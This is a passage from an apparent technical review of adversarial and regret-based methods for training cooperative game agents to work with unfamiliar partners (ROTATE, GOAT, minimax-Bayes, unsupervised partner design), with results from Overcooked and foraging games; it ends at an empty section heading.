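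The ranking of LIPO is convincing, although its agents scored so poorly in self-play that some may have left the area through lack of skill. The gap between CoMeDi and XPM-Sim is less certain. In this test, CoMeDi had a mixed-play weight of 0.25 and a cross-play weight of 0.5, while Sarkar and colleagues recommend making the mixed-play weight twice the cross-play weight. A larger mixed-play weight might have prevented some of the exits. The count also misses agents that stay inside the boundary but keep away from their partner.

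Better tuning may not be enough, because Lauffer and colleagues also found CoMeDi agents sabotaging cross-play games in Cramped Room and in STORM, a coin-collecting game.

For Overcooked, the world-model study reports only scores, with no count of sabotage. Over the five kitchens, XPM-WM teams averaged 12.36 soups with themselves and 0.42 with each other, compared with 9.35 and 2.80 for CoMeDi and 8.95 and 1.32 for LIPO. The researchers interpret the wide gap as a sign of diversity, but sabotage could also produce a cross-play score near zero.

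To compare the populations as training partners, the researchers trained an agent with each one, this time by having it play with the eight teams rather than imitate them. They then tested each agent with new teams made by all three methods. The agents trained with XPM-WM, LIPO and CoMeDi averaged 5.80, 5.66 and 5.11 soups. In a study with 40 people from a local university, who played 20 games each, all three agents scored about the same. The XPM-WM agent's score depended less on how often its human partner served soup or moved about, but more on how often the partner picked up onions.

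LIPO's population therefore produced an agent at least as good as CoMeDi's, although LIPO has no protection against sabotage. This seems at odds with the large effect of mixed-play in Sarkar and colleagues' study. The difference may come from how the final agent learns. An agent that imitates its teams picks up their handshakes and weak play, while one that practises with them can learn to work around a partner's oddities. It also loses little if a few partners never cooperate.

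## Searching against the agent while it trains: ROTATE

LIPO, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi each generate all their partners before the cooperative agent starts to learn. The partners are incompatible with one another, but they aren't chosen for being difficult for the agent. The agent may keep practising with partners it mastered quickly, or develop a weakness that none of them exposes. ADVERSITY targets a particular agent, but that agent never changes. An adaptive search trains a partner against the agent's current weaknesses, lets the agent learn to play with it, and then searches again.

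### Mazes that someone can solve

This kind of search comes from work on generating practice environments. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) wanted to train agents to navigate unfamiliar mazes and needed a program to place the walls. If the program is designed to make the agent fail, it can wall off the exit, and the agent learns nothing.

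Their method, PAIRED, puts a second agent, the antagonist, into the same maze. The program's reward is the antagonist's best score over several attempts minus the trained agent's average score. This difference estimates regret. An impossible maze earns no reward because both agents fail, so the program looks for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the trained agent can't. As the trained agent improves, the program has to find harder ones.

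Dennis and colleagues prove that if success and failure are clearly separated and some policy succeeds in every solvable maze, minimising the worst regret picks a policy that does so too. Cooperative games often have no policy that succeeds with every partner. In the one-move corridor game, for example, no policy succeeds with both the left-swerving and the right-swerving robot. Wang and colleagues also point out that a partner, unlike a maze that stays fixed once the game begins, acts at every step and can change its behaviour when it notices who it is playing with.

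### Generating partners until none is incompatible

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023) brought the alternating search to teamwork in *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone*. Their method, Macop, keeps a small population of partners and trains each one to score high with its own best response, score low with the current agent, and behave unlike the rest of the population. With a population of four, training produces four new partners from the old ones. Macop then drops four of the eight, first the two with the lowest self-play scores and then the two that the agent plays best with.

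The agent then learns to play with the survivors one after another, so it may forget the earlier ones. Yuan and colleagues therefore gave its network several output heads, each a separate way of playing built on shared layers. A new head is kept only if it does clearly better with the new partner than every existing head. The loop ends when the agent's lowest score with any new partner comes close to the partners' average self-play score.

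In a game where a team hunts three kinds of prey, the first round produced three partners that chased one kind and a fourth that chased another. A partner that chased the third kind appeared in the second round, after the agent had learned to handle the others. The loop stopped after seven rounds, with 28 partners and 10 heads. With a fixed set, someone would have had to guess its size beforehand. Yuan and colleagues tested fixed sets of 1 to 15 partners, using a method that trains partners to behave differently from each other. The agent's scores rose with the size of the set, then levelled off below Macop's.

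Macop's agent scored 60% more on average over eight scenarios than a plain agent that adjusted to each partner in turn. A version of LIPO scored 36% more than the plain agent, and the method that rewards different behaviour scored 42% more. These comparisons favour Macop somewhat, because the compared methods, including Macop, generated the test partners. Macop's lead disappeared when the program chose a head at random instead of trying each one with the stranger for a few games.

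Like LIPO, Macop can produce partners that sabotage the agent. Its stopping rule offers some reassurance, because a successful saboteur would have kept the agent's worst score low and the loop would have continued.

### How ROTATE alternates

Wang and colleagues state the aim of ROTATE as a minimax problem. For a tested agent p and a partner q,

minimise over p: the maximum over competent q of [J(best response to q, q) − J(p, q)]

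A partner is competent if its best response scores at least some threshold K with it. Usually no agent can reduce the worst regret to zero, so the goal of training is only to make it small.

The program alternates between two phases, for 20 or 30 rounds depending on the game:

1. It freezes the tested agent and trains a new partner from scratch to cause high regret. A best-response policy trains alongside, with the sole aim of scoring well with this partner.
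2. It adds the partner to a store of all earlier ones and trains the tested agent with partners drawn from the store, each with equal probability.

The tested agent has memory, so it can adapt to what its partner has done. The partners and their best responses see only the current state of the game.

The score of this best-response policy is the first term of the regret. To check the estimates, Wang and colleagues took ten partners, five from a foraging game and five from Counter Circuit, and trained new best responses to them for twice as long. In foraging, the old and new scores were almost identical. In Counter Circuit, the new policies scored only 0.9 points higher on average, but the original policy scored 23 points lower than the new one with one partner and 29 points higher with another. The highest regret in a typical round in this kitchen was only 25 to 50 points, so errors of this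 size can distort the search. In Asymmetric Advantages, the estimated regret stayed below zero after the eighth round. True regret can't be negative, so the best-response policies there must have been worse partners than the tested agent.

### Competence from the start of the game

High regret alone doesn't make a partner competent. In a one-move example from Wang and colleagues, the partner chooses X or Y, and the tested agent chooses A or B:

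| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 |

With X, the team scores 5 whatever the agent does, so regret is 0. With Y, regret is 1 if the agent plays B. A search that maximizes regret therefore picks Y, although every agent, including the best response, scores lower with Y than with X.

The remedy is to add the best response's score, multiplied by a weight λ, to the regret. For an agent that plays B, X is then worth 5λ and Y is worth 1 + λ, so X wins when λ is above a quarter. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. A partner that maximises the combined objective has a best-response score of at least

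λ/(λ + 1) · (highest possible score) + 1/(λ + 1) · (lowest score the tested agent can get with any partner)

A higher λ pushes the guarantee towards the highest possible score. But the guarantee covers only games played from the beginning with the best response, so it doesn't limit what the partner does in positions that the best response never reaches.

### A partner that gives up after one mismatch

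Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a "sabotage game". Two players choose H, T or S at the same time, for up to five rounds. The team earns a point if both choose H or both choose T, and nothing if one chooses H and the other T. If either player chooses S, the team loses a point and the game ends. Both players see all past moves.

Suppose the tested agent always plays H. A stubborn partner always plays T, while a grim partner plays T until there is a mismatch and then plays S. A best response scores 5 with either partner by playing T. The tested agent scores 0 with the stubborn partner and −1 with the grim one, so its regret over the whole game is 5 and 6, respectively. Maximizing regret therefore selects the grim partner. Adding the weighted best-response score doesn't change this, because it adds 5λ to both.

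Per-state regret asks the same question from every position that comes up. For each position, the program estimates how much the best response would score from there on, and how much the tested agent would. It takes the positions from two kinds of games, those that the partner plays with the tested agent and those that it plays with its best response. The competence bonus is also an average over positions, with a weight λ₁ for positions from games with the tested agent and λ₂ for positions from games with the best response. For the two partners above, the averages are:

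| | Stubborn | Grim |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, positions reached with the tested agent | 3 | 3 |
| Regret, positions reached with the best response | 3 | 3.8 |
| Best-response score, positions reached with the tested agent | 3 | 2 |
| Best-response score, positions reached with the best response | 3 | 3 |
| ROTATE objective | 6 + 3λ₁ + 3λ₂ | 6.8 + 2λ₁ + 3λ₂ |

After a mismatch, the grim partner's next move loses the team a point whoever it is playing with, so the regret from that position is 0 and the best-response score is −1. The stubborn partner ranks above the grim partner if λ₁ is greater than 0.8. When λ₁ is zero, the grim partner still ranks higher, whatever the value of λ₂.

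Wang and colleagues' experiments with this game fit the calculation. They recorded how likely the last generated partner was to play S in each of the 341 positions from which play can continue. That probability was close to 1 in more than a third of the positions when regret was measured over whole games, and close to 0 in all of them with ROTATE. Setting λ₁ to 3 and λ₂ to 0 was enough to eliminate S, while setting λ₁ to 0 and λ₂ to 5 left an average probability of 0.08. Adding a competence bonus of 5 to whole-game regret lowered the average only to 0.21. The bonus may have had some effect because policies make random moves in training, so a grim partner sometimes punishes its own best response too.

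To estimate these quantities, the program has to replace one player in the middle of a game. It takes a position that the partner reached with the tested agent and continues with the best response in the agent's place. It also does the reverse, continuing with the tested agent from a position that the partner reached with the best response. If the game can't start from an arbitrary position, the program switches policies partway through, as CoMeDi's mixed-play does. Unlike CoMeDi, which uses positions from games with randomly mixed moves, ROTATE takes its starting positions from the tested agent's actual games.

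This is harder when players have memories, because the new player arrives without having seen the start of the game. In a foraging game where players see only nearby squares, Wang and colleagues gave all policies a common estimate of the hidden state, an idea inspired by off-belief learning. ROTATE scored 0.89 with the estimate and 0.75 without it. CoMeDi scored 0.70.

### What per-state regret still allows

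Wang and colleagues prove that the partner that maximises the full objective is competent on average over the positions it visits. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 4, as they were for foraging and Cramped Room, and the tested agent's worst possible score is 0, the average best-response score is at least 80% of the highest average any partner could have. The partner could still be useless in a few positions. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best partner for the objective, which may not happen with neural networks. It covers only the positions that the current agent reaches. After the next phase of training, the agent may reach others, where nothing prevented the stored partner from learning to sabotage.

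A competent partner can also be implausible. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledged a gap in CoMeDi for games where either player can flash a light at any moment. In such a game, a partner that works only if the other player has just flashed is competent in every position, because a best response can always flash. An agent that doesn't know the signal scores nothing with this partner, so its regret is as high as possible and ROTATE's objective favours the partner.

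This isn't sabotage by Wang and colleagues' definition, under which a training objective encourages sabotage if a partner can gain by making a position hopeless for everyone. They consider a low score with the tested agent desirable as long as the partner stays competent, because it indicates a convention that the agent doesn't know. The light is such a convention, and an agent with a memory could learn it, but few human partners would use it.

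The definition applies to the training objective because the same behaviour can have an innocent cause. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef that stops for the rest of the game if someone comes too close. It may have learned this for safety, or because stopping raised the tested agent's regret. ROTATE's competence bonus discourages partners like this, even though an agent could meet a robot that stops for safety in a real kitchen.

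### Foraging and Overcooked

Wang and colleagues tested ROTATE in the five standard Overcooked kitchens and in a version of Level-Based Foraging where two players on a 7 × 7 grid collect three apples and must pick up each one together. Each game had between 9 and 13 test partners. Some were trained with ordinary self-play, some were trained with BRDiv, and some were hand-written, such as a cook that only serves soup. The researchers tuned BRDiv to avoid partners that score well with their own kind and almost nothing with others, so the test pool consists mostly of partners that act in good faith.

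They compared six other methods. Fictitious co-play, BRDiv and CoMeDi prepare a set of partners in advance. COLE adds policies one at a time, each trained mainly with the members of its population that are hardest to cooperate with. PAIRED, adapted to teamwork, trains the tested agent, one partner and its best response together and keeps no store. Minimax Return uses ROTATE's loop, but its partners simply try to lower the tested agent's score. The results, averaged over six training runs, are in percentages of apples collected for foraging and in points for Overcooked:

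| Game | ROTATE | CoMeDi | COLE | Fictitious co-play | BRDiv | PAIRED | Minimax Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 | 82.5 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 63.8 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 127.1 | 129.0 | 100.3 | 85.8 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 172.7 | 181.6 | 175.0 | 186.2 | 258.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 101.6 | 78.3 | 66.8 | 101.6 | 77.9 |
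| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 77.7 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 50.5 | 36.3 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 50.0 | 72.1 | 44.8 | 75.3 | 64.6 |

ROTATE has the highest score in every game except Asymmetric Advantages. Its lead over CoMeDi is large in three kitchens and less than a quarter of a soup in the other two. Some of this lead may come from training with more partners. Wang and colleagues gave nearly all methods the same number of game steps, which ROTATE used to make 20 or 30 partners, CoMeDi 10 and BRDiv 3 or 4. A new ROTATE partner plays only with the tested agent and its own best response, while a new CoMeDi partner plays with all earlier partners. Making more partners in the same number of steps is a real advantage of ROTATE, but a different one from choosing better partners.

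ROTATE also had the best worst-case result in the same five games, measured as a share of the estimated best-response score. Its lead was sometimes tiny. In Counter Circuit, it got only 0.39 with its worst partner, against PAIRED's 0.38. With networks that imitate Carroll and colleagues' human players, ROTATE was about level with the best method in each kitchen. CoMeDi did equally well in four of the five but dropped to 0.43 in Asymmetric Advantages, where ROTATE reached 0.70.

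The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the method, with three training runs for each version:

- Without the store of past partners, ROTATE did worse in every game except Asymmetric Advantages, probably because the agent forgot earlier conventions.
- With whole-game regret and no competence bonus, it also did worse everywhere except there. Adding the bonus to whole-game regret narrowed the gap in four of the six games.
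- With mixed-play in place of ROTATE's own starting positions, it again did worse everywhere except in Asymmetric Advantages.
- A new agent trained on the finished store, with all the partners available from the start, did worse than the original agent in Counter Circuit, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, and about as well in the other three games.

The evidence for per-state regret is therefore clearer in the sabotage game than in the kitchens, where a simple bonus for competence removes much of the problem. Both agents in the last comparison practised with the same partners, which suggests that the order in which an agent meets its partners can matter.

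Wang and colleagues found seven recognisable styles among the partners in Counter Circuit, including cooks that pass onions over the counter, cooks that receive them and cooks that work alone. They saw no cook block the way or hoard ingredients. In foraging, 2 of the 30 partners had learned to stand idle, so the competence bonus didn't always work.

ROTATE checks for handshakes by replacing a growing share of the best response's moves with random ones. A partner that turns hostile after one wrong move should then score badly even when few moves are random. In Counter Circuit, the average score was 140.6 with no random moves, 140.4 with 10% random moves and 116.8 with 40%. Since 10% is about 40 moves per game, most of these partners can't depend on a fragile opening signal. The test is weaker evidence against a signal that the best response can repeat at any time.

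### Does the hardest partner teach anything?

A partner that causes an agent a lot of trouble may teach it little. Minimax Return shows this most clearly in foraging, where its partners could prevent the team from collecting any apples. The agent that trained with them later collected only 19% of the apples with the test partners. The same method had the best score of all in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone. Its partners there could only get in the way, and the agent learned to work independently.

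A partner with high regret may also be a poor choice for training. Some regret can't be removed, because conventions can conflict, as they do in the corridor game. A training program that always picks the partner with the highest regret may keep returning to these conflicts and stall, even though the agent could still improve with other partners.

Wang and colleagues reply that only their partner search is adversarial. The agent practises with all stored partners equally often, so it spends most of its time with earlier partners. They decided against favouring the hardest stored partners, partly because the agent might then cycle between weaknesses, forgetting one convention while it relearns another. They leave combining the two approaches to future work.

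This only partly answers the objection. Wang and colleagues note that if the agent can't resolve a conflict between two conventions, the search can produce the same convention again in later rounds. They present this as a strength because it keeps challenging the agent. But every copy goes into the store, and drawing evenly from a store full of near-copies gives that conflict a large share of the practice.

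The competence weights give some direct evidence on how difficult a useful partner should be. Raising the weights made the partners easier to play with, and the agent generally scored higher in training. With the test partners, high weights worked best in foraging, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring. Intermediate weights worked best in Counter Circuit, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where partners that were too accommodating taught the agent less. Wang and colleagues have no theory of why competence helps an agent learn, and they chose the weights for each game by trial.

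## Searching only among believable partners: GOAT, minimax-Bayes and partner selection

ROTATE can train a partner to do almost anything a neural network can represent. Its competence bonus discourages useless partners, but not competent ones that behave bizarrely, such as a cook who works only after a flash of light. Another option is to restrict the partners before the search starts, which leaves them fewer ways to sabotage the game but also fewer ways to expose a real weakness.

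### GOAT: an adversary that picks partners from a frozen model

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, call their method GOAT, short for Generative Online Adversarial Training. Before any search, they build a model of how partners behave:

1. They train a population of simulated players. For Overcooked they used Maximum Entropy Population (MEP), a method that gives the population a bonus for varied actions.
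2. They pair the players with each other and record 100,000 games.
3. They train a variational autoencoder on the recordings. One half of this network, the encoder, compresses a game into 16 numbers called a latent vector. The other half, the decoder, takes the vector and the game so far and predicts the player's next move. A penalty keeps the vectors close to a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0.
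4. They freeze the decoder, so that its weights never change again.

Because of the penalty, a vector drawn at random from the bell curve should decode into a plausible player. An earlier method, GAMMA, trains a cooperative agent with partners drawn in this way. GOAT draws them adversarially instead. A small network, the adversary, receives a random vector and turns it into another one, z. The frozen decoder turns z into a partner q, which plays one game with a copy of itself and one with the tested agent p. The training objective is

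minimise over p: the maximum over the adversary of E[J(q, q) − J(p, q)]

The tested agent has no influence on J(q, q), so it minimises the difference by scoring as well as possible with q. GOAT's adversary makes its only decision, which partner to pick, before the game starts. It can't teach a partner to stop cooking when a plate stays untouched, so it can only pick one that already behaves that way. A ROTATE partner, by contrast, can learn a separate reaction to every position.

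The difference J(q, q) − J(p, q) is LIPO's objective with a penalty weight of 1. GOAT uses the partner's self-play score in place of the best response's score, which avoids training a best response to every partner but makes the search miss specialists. For example, the scripted cook that only fetches dishes and serves would score 0 with its own copy, so its estimated regret could never rise above 0. GOAT would therefore have no reason to pick this cook, even if the decoder could produce it, although some agents do well with it and others score nothing.

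### Tests in a matrix game and two kitchens

Chaudhary and colleagues first tried GOAT in a one-move game where one player chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and both receive the payoff in that cell. Several groups of cells give a payoff, and the amount differs between groups. Plain self-play, MEP and a method that rewards varied sequences of moves found only some of these groups. CoMeDi found all of them and chose the best one most often, but it spread its other choices about evenly, regardless of payoff. GOAT also found all of them, and it chose the groups with low payoffs less often.

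GOAT's decoder had learned from eight CoMeDi policies, and CoMeDi had already found all the solutions, so this doesn't show that GOAT discovers solutions itself. The search contributed the weighting of those solutions. Whether that weighting helps depends on the partners, since an agent that neglects a low-reward convention will do worse with a partner that uses only that convention.

In Overcooked, the GOAT experiments focused on two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. The second offers both onions and tomatoes, so the cooks also have to agree on a soup. When paired with a network trained to imitate human play, GOAT's agents scored higher than those of four methods that use simulated partners, including GAMMA, and they learned faster. These results cover five training runs per method. Each regret estimate takes an extra self-play game, and the comparison of learning speed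 should count those games.

Then 40 people recruited online played six rounds each, one with GOAT's agent and one with each of five rivals, in random order. The rivals were GAMMA, MEP, CoMeDi, fictitious co-play and an agent trained with an imitation of human play. In Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT's agent scored 38% more than GAMMA's, the previous best. In Counter Circuit, it scored significantly more than three of the rivals, but not significantly more than GAMMA (p = 0.35) or MEP (p = 1). Chaudhary and colleagues attribute this to all three methods coming close to the best possible score there.

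The uncertainty around the 38% is hard to judge. The study had 240 games, 40 per agent, split between two kitchens. The reported p-value for GOAT's lead over CoMeDi in Multi-strategy Counter is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰. With 40 games per agent, a t-test gives a value that small only if the gap is more than a thousand times its standard error. The tests may have counted many measurements from the same game as independent. The p-value for the lead over GAMMA, about 10⁻¹⁶, may have the same problem. The direction of the result is plausible because it agrees with the simulated tests, but its size could easily differ in another sample.

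Participants also rated whether each agent adapted to them, acted like a human and was frustrating. Chaudhary and colleagues chart the ratings and mean scores without printing the values. They interpret the ratings as showing that GOAT's agent seemed more adaptive than its rivals in the harder kitchen and about as frustrating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, a later study with 73 people, compares its method with several of the same rivals but not with GOAT.

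### Can a frozen model produce a saboteur?

Chaudhary and colleagues write that the generative model is "not capable of simulating self-sabotage or handshaking behaviors", because the decoder learned only from players rewarded for cooperating and the adversary can't change it. This is a good argument about incentives, since neither MEP nor the decoder's training rewards a low score, but it doesn't establish what the decoder will do in a game.

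In one version of GOAT, the adversary minimised the tested agent's score. It soon settled on one region of the latent space, where one of the partners it found stood still in a corner. The frozen decoder can therefore produce useless partners, but the regret objective kept them out because a partner that stands still also scores nothing with its own copy. The adversary that maximised regret kept moving to new regions as the agent adapted, and the agent trained this way did better with an imitation of human play in Multi-strategy Counter.

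A partner that cooks well with its own copy and gives up with strangers would pass the regret test. Whether the decoder can produce one depends on the recorded games:

- **Saboteurs in the data.** Lauffer and colleagues found that CoMeDi agents sabotaged games with strangers in Cramped Room. A decoder trained on such agents would learn to imitate them. The matrix game used CoMeDi data, but a single move leaves no room for a handshake.
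- **Mismatched pairs.** The recordings for Overcooked cover pairs of players from the population, and two players with different habits may block each other until time runs out. The decoder sees the game so far, so it can learn to cook with a familiar partner and to get stuck with an unfamiliar one. Nobody meant any harm, but the tested agent's score is just as low.
- **Unfamiliar games.** The tested agent can lead its partner into situations that never came up in the recordings. The decoder then has nothing to imitate, and its moves may make no sense.

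Vectors between known policies can also cause problems. Suppose the recordings contain robots that swerve left and robots that swerve right. A vector halfway between them might decode into a robot that picks a side at random. This robot scores a half with its copy and a half with any other agent, so its regret is 0 and the search will not select it. In a longer game, a blended policy could be more harmful, for example by switching from one division of labour to another halfway through making a soup.

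Chaudhary and colleagues checked what the decoder does between policies in the latent space, using the matrix game, a latent vector of two numbers and four CoMeDi policies. Across that space, the decoder chose only cells that belonged to those four policies. This is encouraging, but the matrix game lasts one move, and they report no such check for Overcooked.

The search also needs to stay where the decoder is reliable, so the program penalises the adversary for drifting away from the bell curve and puts hard limits on the vectors it can choose. The published settings include a scale of 60 for the mean of these vectors. If 60 is the limit, the search could go far beyond the few units around 0 where the decoder's training data lie, and only the penalty would discourage it.

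### Partners that the model leaves out

The search can't find a reasonable partner that the decoder doesn't represent. If every player in the population carries onions around the counter in Counter Circuit, there may be no vector for a cook that passes them over it. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends heavily on having enough data, because a decoder trained on a few examples will memorise them.

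Even a large dataset can underrepresent some kinds of partner. Teiletche and colleagues recorded which tasks different cooperative agents took on in Overcooked. Agents trained with MEP populations or self-play policies almost never loaded an onion, probably because their training partners nearly always did it for them. GOAT's recordings also came from MEP players, though in other kitchens, so they may contain few partners that leave the onions to someone else.

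Training with a generative model of partners isn't always better than training directly on the population the model learned from. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) introduces TALENTS, another method that learns a model of partners, and compares it with GAMMA and with an agent trained directly on the population. TALENTS did best in most kitchens, but in Forced Coordination the agent trained directly on the population outscored both TALENTS and GAMMA.

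### Minimax-Bayes: changing only the probabilities

A learned model can produce players that no one has ever watched. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, avoid this by fixing the list of partners. The adversary decides only how often the agent meets each of them. If β(q) is the probability of meeting partner q, the objective is

maximise over p: the minimum over β of Σ β(q) · J(p, q)

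The sum runs over all partners on the list, including a copy of the agent. At each step, the program estimates the agent's score with every partner, moves some probability towards the partners with low scores and then improves the agent on the new mixture. In the cooking experiments, it also picked a partner at random 5% of the time to keep all the score estimates up to date.

In the corridor game, with one left-swerving and one right-swerving robot on the list, the worst mixture is half and half, and the best policy is to toss a coin, which scores a half with each robot. An agent that always swerves left also averages a half on that mixture, but it scores 0 with the right-swerving robot. The agent therefore has to be good against every mixture, not just a best response to the worst one. Villin and colleagues build on an earlier proof that such an agent exists for any finite list. Its lowest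 score on the list is as high as any policy can achieve.

#### Score or regret

An adversary that minimises the score can again choose a hopeless partner. If the list includes a robot that always drives straight into a collision, the adversary can give it all the probability, and the agent learns nothing. Villin and colleagues therefore also define a version where the adversary maximises regret, which is always 0 for this robot. This version requires estimating the best-response score for every partner, which takes a lot of computation.

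They argue that the less compute-intensive version is safe when the list is "non-degenerative", meaning that for each partner, at least two policies score differently. This condition is weak. If agents can score only 0 to 1 points with one partner but up to 100 with every other, the list still meets the condition, and the adversary will still concentrate on the first partner.

A small experiment shows what the choice between score and regret changes. Villin and colleagues used three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. Both get 4 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The players have separate scores, so this isn't a purely cooperative game. The list had nine simple strategies, and the results with them were:

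| Training | Average score | Lowest score | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary minimises score | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Adversary maximises regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| All partners equally likely | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |

Each method came out best on the measure it targets. The agent trained on lowest scores learned mostly to defect, because the adversary kept pairing it with a partner that always defects. It rarely met cooperative partners and never learned to respond to them. Two copies of it get 3 points each when they could have got 12, which accounts for the regret of 9.

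#### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee covers partners on the list and any mixture of them. Villin and colleagues extend it to partners that are close to the list. They measure the distance between two partners by adding up the differences in their action probabilities in each situation and taking the largest total. If every real partner is within ε of one on the list, the agent's lowest score with real partners can fall short of the guaranteed one by less than

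ε · T² · R / 2

where T is the number of steps in a game and R is the largest reward in a single step. In Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked, T is 400 and R is 20, which makes the possible shortfall 1.6 million times ε. Even a partner within 0.001 could cost up to 1,600 points according to this formula, in a game where teams with one pot score under 400. The formula is valid, but it promises nothing about real kitchens.

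The cooking experiments used two kitchens from Melting Pot, a collection of test games. The players cook tomato soup, and each sees only part of the kitchen. Villin and colleagues trained ten partners with different preferences, such as how much they value the other player's points. They then trained ten more the same way from another random seed, to serve as strangers, and added Melting Pot's own test partners. The scores are averages over both kitchens and three training runs:

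| Training | Listed partners: mean | Lowest | New seed: mean | Lowest | Melting Pot: mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary minimises score | 267 | 225 | 196 | 66 | 274 | 225 |
| Adversary maximises regret | 232 | 144 | 172 | 65 | 207 | 149 |
| All partners equally likely | 210 | 97 | 151 | 34 | 172 | 106 |
| Self-play | 125 | 16 | 117 | 7 | 101 | 29 |

The adversarial mixtures did better than equal probabilities in every column. With the new partners, the standard errors of the means were 6 for the score-minimising method, 15 for the regret-maximising one and 20 for equal probabilities, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

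Part of the gain probably has little to do with robustness. An agent trained with all listed partners equally often optimises its average score over them, so it should have the best average. It came third, so it must have stopped well short of its best policy. In one kitchen, it still scored close to 0 with at least one listed partner. Villin and colleagues suggest that shifting the probabilities speeds up learning by acting as a curriculum. They also suspect that their best-response estimates were too rough, which would explain why the regret version did worse.

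The lowest score depends heavily on which partners are on the list. It dropped from 225 to 66 with new partners made by the same method as the old ones, with only the random seed changed, so the earlier minimum was a poor guide.

### Unsupervised partner design: why the hardest partners aren't chosen

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, do without any population or recordings. They build partners from the agent itself:

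1. The program picks a number ε between 0 and 1 at random. The partner moves at random with probability ε and otherwise copies the agent's current policy.
2. Some partners' random moves are biased, for instance towards going left or standing still.
3. The program creates 8,192 such partners and plays ten games between the agent and each one.
4. It keeps the 512 partners whose scores varied most over the ten games, and the agent trains with them. Every fourth training loop, it builds a new set.

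The variance of the scores is an estimate of how much the agent can learn. If the agent always fails or always succeeds with a partner, the variance is 0. It is highest when half the games score nothing and half score the maximum.

In preliminary experiments, Ruhdorfer and colleagues tried choosing the partners with the lowest average scores, but the program mostly picked partners that moved almost completely at random, and learning stalled. They explain that earlier methods could favour hard partners because their populations were bounded, so even the hardest member could do some cooking. When a program can keep generating worse partners, the hardest ones soon become useless. Minimax Return, a competing method to ROTATE, had the same problem in foraging.

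High variance has a drawback of its own, since a partner's random moves can cause it. In the corridor game, a right-swerving agent and three possible partners give these values:

| Partner | Average score | Variance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerves right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swerves left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The method would choose the coin-tosser, from which no agent can learn anything, and discard the left-swerving robot, which reveals the missing convention. The example is extreme, because in longer games and with partly random policies, clashing conventions rarely produce exactly the same score every time. But it shows that variance and regret can rank partners in opposite ways.

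In Overcooked, the choice of partners mattered less than how the program generated them. Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested agents with four to nine unfamiliar partners per kitchen, including scripted cooks, agents trained with BRDiv, and partners that moved at random or stood still. Their method extends E3T, which uses the same ε throughout training.

| Kitchen | Fictitious co-play | MEP | E3T | New method, partners not scored | New method in full |
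|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 44.2 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 106.9 | 108.1 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 68.6 | 136.2 | 127.9 | 164.0 | 181.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 48.2 | 40.3 | 58.4 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Counter Circuit | 14.4 | 12.7 | 55.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| Forced Coordination | 50.6 | 48.8 | 41.3 | 45.7 | 48.7 |
| Average | 45.2 | 67.8 | 76.8 | 90.0 | 94.4 |

Selecting by variance added 4.4 points on average, about four fifths of it from Asymmetric Advantages. The full method led E3T by 17.6 points, and 13.2 of those came from generating partners with random levels of noise and biased moves. Both the noise and the biased moves mattered, since a version with selection but no biased moves averaged only 85.6. In Forced Coordination, the best agent was again one trained directly on a population, in this case by fictitious co-play. Each cook there depends entirely on the other's work, and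 a noisy copy of the agent may be a poor substitute for a competent stranger. The checkpoints that Ruhdorfer and colleagues later published average 69.26 in Coordination Ring, which matches the paper.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues also noticed that the selected partners favoured one direction, such as right, early in training and the other direction later. They think this breaks the agent's expectations and so raises the variance. The switch resembles a change of convention, but only at the level of single moves. Adding noise to a cook that carries onions round the counter is unlikely to produce one that passes them across it. They say that their partners differ mainly in competence and simple action habits.

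Twelve people then played 144 games with four agents. The new method's agent scored significantly higher than those trained by self-play, MEP and E3T, and participants preferred it overall. The third kitchen in the study is Coordination Ring in the main text but Cramped Room in the appendix, so one of them must be wrong. MEP and E3T ranked differently with people than with artificial partners, which Ruhdorfer and colleagues take as a reason to keep running human studies.

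A second version of the method chooses kitchens and partners together, using small random kitchens, some of them impossible. Because different kitchens allow different scores, it divides the variance by the square of the mean. For a game that either succeeds, with probability s, or fails, this gives (1 − s)/s. The plain variance is proportional to s(1 − s) and is highest at s = 0.5. The divided variance is 1 at s = 0.5 and 9 at s = 0.1, so it favours combinations that the agent rarely solves. This version averaged 58.9 points in test kitchens, compared with 49.9 when the program chose both kitchens and partners at random. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, as presented at a 2026 conference, describes the aim as partners that are neither too easy nor too difficult, which fits the plain variance better than the divided one.

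### What a narrower search gives up

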